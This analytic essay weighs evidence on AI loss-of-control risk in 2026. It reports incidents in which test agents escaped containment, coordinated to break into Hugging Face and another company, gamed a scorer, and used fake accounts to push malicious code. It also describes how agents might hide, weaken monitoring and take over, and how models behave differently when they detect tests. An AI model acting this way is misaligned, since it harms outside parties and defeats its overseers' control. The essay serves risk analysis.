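The fear of losing control is that AI systems could do great harm without anyone wanting them to, whereas a biological attack needs a person who wants to carry it out. Until 2026, the case for this fear rested mainly on arguments and laboratory experiments.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) raised the idea of machines taking over before computers existed, and Alan Turing cited it the one time he wrote about losing control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned more precisely that a machine too fast for people to interrupt will pursue the purpose they gave it, which may not be the one they wanted. Later writers, such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, added instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would tend to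 share subgoals such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

### What experts expected in February

Five months before the incident, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summed up the evidence with help from more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require the systems to have the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and a setting that gives them enough access to do damage.

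Bengio and colleagues saw "early signs" of the relevant abilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". In laboratories, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But models that tried this usually failed in basic ways, or people caught them. Agents also lost track of long tasks and handled unexpected events badly, so Bengio and colleagues judged long autonomous operation "not yet feasible".

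They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Some experts thought extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### What happened in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models left the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of the company's research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this attack the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

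OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

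To pass their test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But many wrote in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would reject an answer they had got by cheating, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

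Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered.

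Some people doubted OpenAI's motives for announcing this. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But the most alarming figures came from the outside investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI.

### The other disclosures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It ran hacking tests on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% (one run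 in 79) for the other six models combined.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm but was a serious incident.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes a third case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on their tasks together. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before the public did. According to the Washington Examiner, Meta has reported a similar incident. The July attack was unusually large, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

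### How far along the road to takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Her sense is that the agents got over "50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. She is describing how far they got, not the probability of a takeover. Her comparison is with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some ended their own runs early to get information for the rest.

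Cotra expects agents to be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could end up controlling it, and by then governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

"50% of the way" is hard to interpret because nobody knows the full distance. Her scenario also requires four things to go wrong in turn: agents establish themselves, nobody finds them, newer models join them, and people hand over enough power. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 6% chance. At 80% each, it has a 41% chance. The July incident is evidence mostly about the early steps, so people who agree about what happened can still disagree widely about the chance of takeover.

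Her forecast about agents' abilities usefully includes a date. But an absence of reports of agents hiding in spring 2027 would be only weak evidence against it, since agents might be able to hide but not try, or might hide successfully.

Others in the industry were also alarmed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who is most worried that the agents cooperated, because AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Resignations and calls to slow AI development followed.

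### The case for a smaller step

Critics point out that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models to find out what they could do. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when they were run with ChatGPT's usual set-up and instructions. It also says its current monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

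Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned people worried about AI not to claim too much. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. If so, he argued in a post reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the attack couldn't show that such training fails. He wasn't sure the training would have prevented the attack. His suspicion is also less plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI presumably gave alignment training to a model it was going to sell.

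The missing safeguards are a good reason not to expect ordinary ChatGPT users to set off attacks like this one, but a weaker reason not to expect them in AI companies' own laboratories. Beth Barnes of METR argues that companies should keep testing models with few restrictions, because otherwise nobody learns how dangerous they are. If companies do, the conditions of July will recur with more capable models. Even a 100-fold reduction can leave many incidents when there are enough agents. If it cut the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a company with a million runs a day would still have 100 incidents daily. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

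Another objection is that the agents were only trying to get a high test score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that an AI earns more reward by completing a task in an unintended way. In its old example, the AI player in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. David Spies, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, partly blames the test, because it accepted only the intended solution and the AI had to guess which one that was.

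That explanation makes the agents sound less sinister, but it is very close to what Wiener predicted. He expected machines to pursue the wrong purpose effectively, even if they didn't hate people or want power. Breaking into another company to improve a test score is a clear example.

The objection is stronger against the idea that the agents had a cause of their own. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put great effort into fooling the scorer. They also weren't united. Some refused to take part, and one hesitated over whether the attack was authorised, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. But the refusals didn't protect anyone outside. The investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but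 none did.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the small amount of damage reassured some people, including the economist Tyler Cowen. The blog replies that the first symptom of cancer may be only a mild cough. This comparison is partly circular, because doctors know from millions of patients how cancer develops, and nobody has such a record for AI incidents. Still, the July damage was limited largely because the agents were looking for information about a scorer. They had gained far more access than they needed for that.

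### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will pursue the goal it was given in ways nobody intended | Yes |
| AI will gather access and resources that would serve many goals | Partly. Some agents collected credentials and access for the group that were no use for their own task |
| AI will deceive people to protect its plans | Rarely |
| AI will resist shutdown or escape for good | No sign of it, but the outside investigators studied only 7–13 July |
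| Monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time | No, though OpenAI's strongest monitoring wasn't running |

The fourth row is the least certain. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and only the company has examined that period. The investigators also had just six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Platformer quotes them admitting that they might have missed any.

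The incident wasn't a loss of control under the definition Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires "no clear path to regaining control", and says the evidence so far concerns particular abilities, not the full outcome. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition, so somebody who counts a week of undetected attacks as a loss of control isn't misusing the term. The definition matters in practice because California's rules include loss of control among the incidents AI developers should report.

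The main judgement in the *International AI Safety Report* therefore still holds, because nothing in July showed that AI systems could stop people from regaining control. Its view that long autonomous operation wasn't yet feasible held up much less well. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling every seven months, which implies growth of only about 64% in five months (2^(5/7) = 1.64). But that trend describes agents working alone, and the July agents shared their discoveries and continued each other's unfinished work. Bengio and colleagues understated how soon AI systems would mount a sustained attack that nobody had ordered. It is still impossible to say whether they or anyone else understated the chance of a takeover.

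### Why good test results reassure less than they seem to

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. A few weeks later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would still pass them.

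Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. A safe model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose a dangerous model detects the tests in 96% of cases and then behaves like a safe one. It would pass 92% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to 9.7%.

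The real tests of Mythos 5.2 are probably worth more than that. A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and even when it is sure, it can behave as it would anywhere else. The value of a test depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for this in the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

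*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the sister model, Fable 5.2, which suggests that the effect can be large. The model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when the instructions added that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative.

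In contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

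These findings may not conflict. The sentence given to Fable 5.2 mentioned what the benchmark measured, so it also hinted at the test's purpose. The July agents recognized that they were in a test, but this didn't make them behave better, because they took its purpose to be getting the answer accepted. A model's guess about what testers want seems to matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

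A model that wrongly guesses that its surroundings are simulated can also endanger people outside the test. AISI reran its incident in simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model has guessed the test's purpose, because its reason to behave well may be missing in real use.

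Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up work. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could produce the same test results.

Anthropic's rating of "low" may still be correct, since it refers to high-stakes harm and none of the incidents made public in 2026 did harm on that scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment that covers Mythos 5, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. But the rating is weaker evidence than a long record of safe behaviour in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Companies can build such a record only if they can see what their agents are doing, and AISI finds that several properties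 that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

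## What company insiders, investors and insurers say and do

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, so their warnings might reveal dangers that outsiders can't measure. Investors and insurers see less, but they lose money when they misjudge a risk. If either group knows how large the risk is, what they say or do with their money should show it.

### Warnings from inside the companies

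In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The sentence gave no probability and no date, so people with very different estimates could agree to it. By late 2026 some insiders were being more specific:

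| Date | Who | What might happen | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Company heads and researchers | Extinction | Not given | Not given |
| July 2026 | 1,171 AI company employees | AI progress outruns human control | "A real risk" | Not given |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI agents become able to take over the internet | Not given | 6–12 months |
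| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | AI takeover | About 10% | The following year |

The employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask it to use them yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request. The joint statement doesn't mention extinction, but some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive".

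Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, but didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build these AI systems.

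The 10% estimate that people associate with this resignation came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, not from Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one.

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in July, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), so he had about two months to learn what his new colleagues believed. TechSpot also reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about a superintelligence that AI systems might build by improving themselves. His access to unreleased models therefore probably helps him judge how soon such a system might arrive, but he has mostly the same arguments as people outside about whether it would kill everyone.

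A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower development. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

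ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman named two dangers: losing control of powerful systems and letting a few organisations control them. Slowing down wouldn't necessarily help with the second, and could make it worse if only a few companies were allowed to continue.

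Amodei's warning is the easiest to check because the period it covers ends in September 2027. Company leaders have tended to be right about what AI would do, but it has taken up to three times as long as they predicted, so his deadline could extend to September 2029. He was also describing what a swarm could do, so a year in which it didn't happen wouldn't prove him wrong.

Christiano gave a 10% chance of a takeover within one year, and Hubinger gave the same chance of everyone dying within ten years. Both numbers are personal judgements. Analysts outside the companies also disagreed. Peter Slattery of MIT told ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), that he gave the danger some credence but thought it very uncertain whether AI could keep improving itself. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk got far more attention than its likelihood deserved.

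### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Some people suspect that insiders exaggerate the risks of AI, because saying a product could end the world promotes it as powerful, and because safety rules can be harder on smaller rivals. Others suspect the opposite, because people with well-paid jobs and valuable shares have good reasons not to alarm customers and regulators.

People who have left the industry and have nothing to sell should sound less alarmed than the companies if the warnings are mainly advertising, and more alarmed if jobs and shares keep employees quiet. Coxon was more alarmed, but this is weak evidence because people who leave an AI company feeling relaxed don't usually announce it. Hubinger was just as blunt while still employed at Anthropic, so its staff, or at least its senior staff, can evidently say such things in public.

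Advertising also doesn't explain everything that insiders have said. Saying that a product is extremely powerful might attract customers, but saying that the company has no plan for controlling the next one probably wouldn't. Amodei doesn't always take the most alarming position, either. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, criticised "doomerism" and the sensational language of some earlier warnings.

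The suspicion that AI companies want rules that benefit them is more plausible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that independent bodies test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block models with unacceptable risks. The threshold would spare small companies, and the rules would apply first to Anthropic and its largest competitors. But they would also make it more expensive for a newcomer to catch up. Amodei could be right that the public needs these rules even if he might benefit from them.

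A subtler bias comes from who takes these jobs. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes AI's dangers seriously, so it presumably attracts people who were already worried. Their views could be much gloomier than average even if they had learned nothing alarming since joining.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's own survey offers some evidence of how its staff differ from everyone else. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to staff and US adults in August 2026. A Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 and 10,980, and also the growth figures in the last row here:

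| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the job they have now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Median economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

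The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They also saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about how much AI will improve. Sacher and colleagues attribute this gap to different experiences of AI, which fits the third row, since staff save more time with AI and so expect more from it.

That experience could make staff better or worse forecasters. They saw rapid progress early, and most outsiders have underestimated AI. But many staff write software, which AI does unusually well, and they may be too quick to assume that AI will do other work equally well.

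The survey's main findings are about progress and work, so they can't confirm Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. To test this, a company could anonymously survey all its staff on how likely they think a catastrophe is by a given date, and publish the full spread of answers. That would be much better evidence than posts by the few people willing to speak in public.

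### Do they act as if they believe it?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In November it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). It seems natural to conclude that its leaders don't really believe their warnings.

An executive could keep building AI while believing almost anything about the risk. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if only rivals build superintelligence, but 18% if the executive's own, more careful company builds it too. That executive would carry on, as would one who thinks the chance is 0.1%. Coxon attributes similar reasoning to Anthropic, whose staff, he says, believe nobody else will act responsibly. People who own shares in the company also have a financial incentive to believe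 this. The argument depends on the drop from 20% to 18%, which nobody can check.

Steps that require a company to give something up are more informative. Amodei's plan in September had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two require coordination, first across the industry and then between governments. On 30 November he went a little further. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

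A six-week delay matters to a company in a race, but it is a small sacrifice for people who think the race might kill everybody. The company announced the delay 11 days after its flotation, and that timing doesn't help much in judging the motive. If it had wanted to impress investors with its caution, it would have made the announcement before selling the shares, but it may have waited because it expected them to dislike the delay.

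Altman's position has a similar tension. He called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and said on the same day that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The day before Anthropic's IPO, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the sentence Amodei signed in 2023, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers, who included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

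### The prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about the main risks to its business, and they can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI argues that before Anthropic faced these obligations, talking about extinction had little downside for the company because it helped it stand out from competitors.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. The company also said that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that some have become better at concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

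This is only weak evidence against the idea that the warnings were just marketing. Companies can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for listing one that never happens, so their lawyers have good reason to list too many. The length of the section is even weaker evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider an existential threat, had the second-longest section, at 50,400 words.

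In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He also concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, a process that Amodei said could outrun people's ability to control it. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had said publicly that he put the chance of extinction at more than 10% and that his employer had no plan for superintelligence. An investor who read only the passages that Nolan quotes would be less worried than Hubinger.

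Anthropic's formal account of the risk looks understated compared with what Hubinger, one of its senior people, believes, though this doesn't show that he is right. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which suggests that Hubinger isn't an outlier at the top of the company.

### What interest rates can reveal

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. This provides almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has no reason to sell Anthropic's shares and buy another company's, because extinction would make both worthless.

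Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked instead at real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) A lender gives up spending now in order to spend more later, so the rate depends on how much people value money later. In a simple version of the standard formula,

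real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of death for everyone, g is the growth of income per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer.

Expected growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now. More of them try to borrow and fewer want to save, which pushes rates up. The chance of extinction raises rates because a lender might not live to spend the repayment. If the chance of extinction within a year is 1%, a lender who would otherwise accept a repayment of £100 at the end of the year needs about £101 (100 / 0.99), so each percentage point of yearly risk adds about one percentage point to the rate.

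If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and income per person grows by 2% a year, the formula gives a rate of 3% with no risk of extinction. Hubinger's 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year if the risk is constant, and would raise the rate to about 4%. Without that risk, the 17.1% growth that Anthropic's staff implied for 2030 would give a rate of about 18% for that year. One such year would add about half a percentage point to the average rate over a 30-year loan, and ten would add about five points.

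Chow and colleagues found that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI (AI that causes enormous growth or a disaster) was probably decades away, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Rates have risen since, but remain far below boom levels. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was roughly 1.5% in January 2023 and roughly 2.5% in late 2025, according to Treasury data. Ordinary causes, such as government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, are a much more likely explanation than a new 1% yearly risk of extinction, though that would produce a rise of about the same size. The 2.5% yield is still below what the formula gives with no transformative AI.

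*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) suggests that low interest rates are even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI will arrive soon. In its model, people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives get a larger share of its benefits, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%.

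### Why investors might stay calm about extinction

The argument works much better for a boom than for extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and that bond prices ignore it, and so bets against ten-year bonds. The trader can't use the winnings if everyone dies, and the bonds pay out in full if everyone survives, so the bet helps only if other investors become frightened and sell before then. A trader who correctly expects a boom can make money as rates rise and still be able to use it.

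People who expect extinction could still push rates up by borrowing to spend now. But banks lend against income and property, and they want repayments to start the next month. Most people who fear AI also don't seem to live as if they were about to die. Some might even save more, to pay for safety research or to have reserves in case they survive the disaster.

Investors can also disagree about growth without interest rates showing it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI's main benefit were medicines that nobody can buy yet, for example, people might save for them instead of borrowing to buy more of what already exists. And an investor who sees some chance of a boom and some chance of a long slump could accept the same rate as one who expects neither.

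Low interest rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't expect the kind of sustained boom that Anthropic's staff seem to expect. One of these groups is badly wrong, and investors have no special track record on AI to suggest it must be the staff. Interest rates give hardly any evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Why insurers leave AI out

Insurers have to think about disasters in a way that shareholders don't. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI liabilities from their policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

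An insurer can exclude a risk because the losses would arrive together, even if each one is unlikely, so these exclusions don't necessarily mean that insurers consider AI too dangerous to insure. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in 95% of years, which is easy to plan for. If all 10,000 companies use the same AI model and a single fault would hit every one of them, it will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. That could bankrupt the insurer, even though each company's chance of making a claim is still 1% a year.

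Insurers may also exclude AI risks simply because they lack data, or because they want to sell AI cover separately at a higher price. Some already sell it separately, including the German company Munich Re, which has insured businesses against errors by AI systems since 2018.

None of this is evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Exclusions are more relevant to disasters short of extinction, such as the botnet that Amodei fears. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed the $137 billion in insured losses that the reinsurer Swiss Re counted from all the world's natural catastrophes in 2024. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned its investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning was about the size of the loss. To learn how likely insurers think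 such a loss is, people would need to know what one of them would charge to cover it.

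## What the cases share and how to weigh the uncertainty

People have misjudged AI in both directions. The table compares what they said in each of the nine cases with what has happened since.

| Case | What people said | What has happened | Direction of the error | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | No outcome yet | Not obviously too low on likelihood, perhaps too low on priority | Weak |
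| AI researchers | Median of 5% for extinction or something similar | No outcome yet | Unknown | No verdict |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Slower progress than occurred | AI beat most of the forecasts | Too low | Firm |
| Election deepfakes | Fakes would disrupt the elections of 2024 | Few fakes and no visible effect on results | Too high | Firm for large effects only |
| Chatbots and mental health | Most lists of risks ranked it low or left it out | Lawsuits and some documented harm | Ranked too low, size unknown | Moderate |
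| Jobs | Mass unemployment | US unemployment of 4%, but fewer young people in exposed occupations | Too high so far | Open until 2030 |
| Biological weapons | AI would match virologists on a test after 2030, and would help novices in the laboratory | It matched them by April 2025, but didn't help more novices finish a trial | Too low on the test, too high on the trial | Firm for the test, open for attacks |
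| Loss of control | Long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" | Five months later, 700 agents attacked another company | Too low on ability | Firm on ability, open on takeover |
| Insiders and investors | Some insiders put extinction or takeover at 10% or more, while interest rates imply no boom | No outcome yet | Unknown | No verdict |

### Too slow about ability, too fast about society

People usually underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but overestimated how much it would change society by a given date. With chatbots, the mistake was to leave harm to mental health near the bottom of the list of risks.

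A plausible reason for this difference is that an AI company can raise a test score by itself. To change an election or an industry, it also needs voters to pay attention or managers to reorganise the work, and any of them can delay the change. Forecasters who predict AI's effects from its abilities alone leave those people out.

But the pattern rests on very few cases. If each error were equally likely to run either way, three errors about ability (in mathematics, virology and sustained attacks) would all run in the same direction a quarter of the time. There would be a 1 in 32 chance that they all ran one way while three errors about effects (on elections, jobs and novices in the laboratory) all ran the other. These odds assume that the cases are independent, but the same improvement in language models lies behind every surprise about ability. The jobs case is also unresolved, and it is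 easy to find a pattern by sorting cases after seeing how they came out.

There are exceptions. Forecasters overestimated how well AI would do on a software repair test, the dates company leaders predicted were mostly too early, and AI spread through workplaces faster than most forecasters expected.

These cases are all famous, so they are not a random sample of what people have said about AI. Deepfakes and job losses became famous as warnings, before anyone could know the outcome, so the actual harm could easily fall short of what was predicted. Chatbots' effects on mental health became famous only after people had been harmed, which makes almost everyone look careless for not ranking them higher. A fairer test would take an old list, such as the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2021, and check every item, including those that never became famous.

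Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show whether estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low. Someone might put the chance that AI becomes able to cause a disaster by 2030 at 20%, and the chance that it then does so at 50%, for a risk of 10%. If this person expects abilities to arrive too late and effects too soon, the right figures might be 60% and 15%. The risk would then be 9%, because the two errors would nearly cancel out.

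### When a precaution hides the danger

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. In 1987 governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs, gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that the agreement prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody can identify the people who would have had them, so someone who remembers only the warnings and sees no epidemic could easily decide that scientists had exaggerated.

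A quiet period counts less against a warning if people took precautions. Suppose a warning has an even chance of being right. If it is right, the harm has an 80% chance of happening when nobody acts, and precautions would prevent nine in ten such disasters. After a quiet period, the chance that the warning was right falls from 50% to 17% if nobody took precautions, but only to 48% if people did. In the second case, the quiet is almost no evidence against the warning, but people who gave the warning shouldn't cite it as evidence in their favor either.

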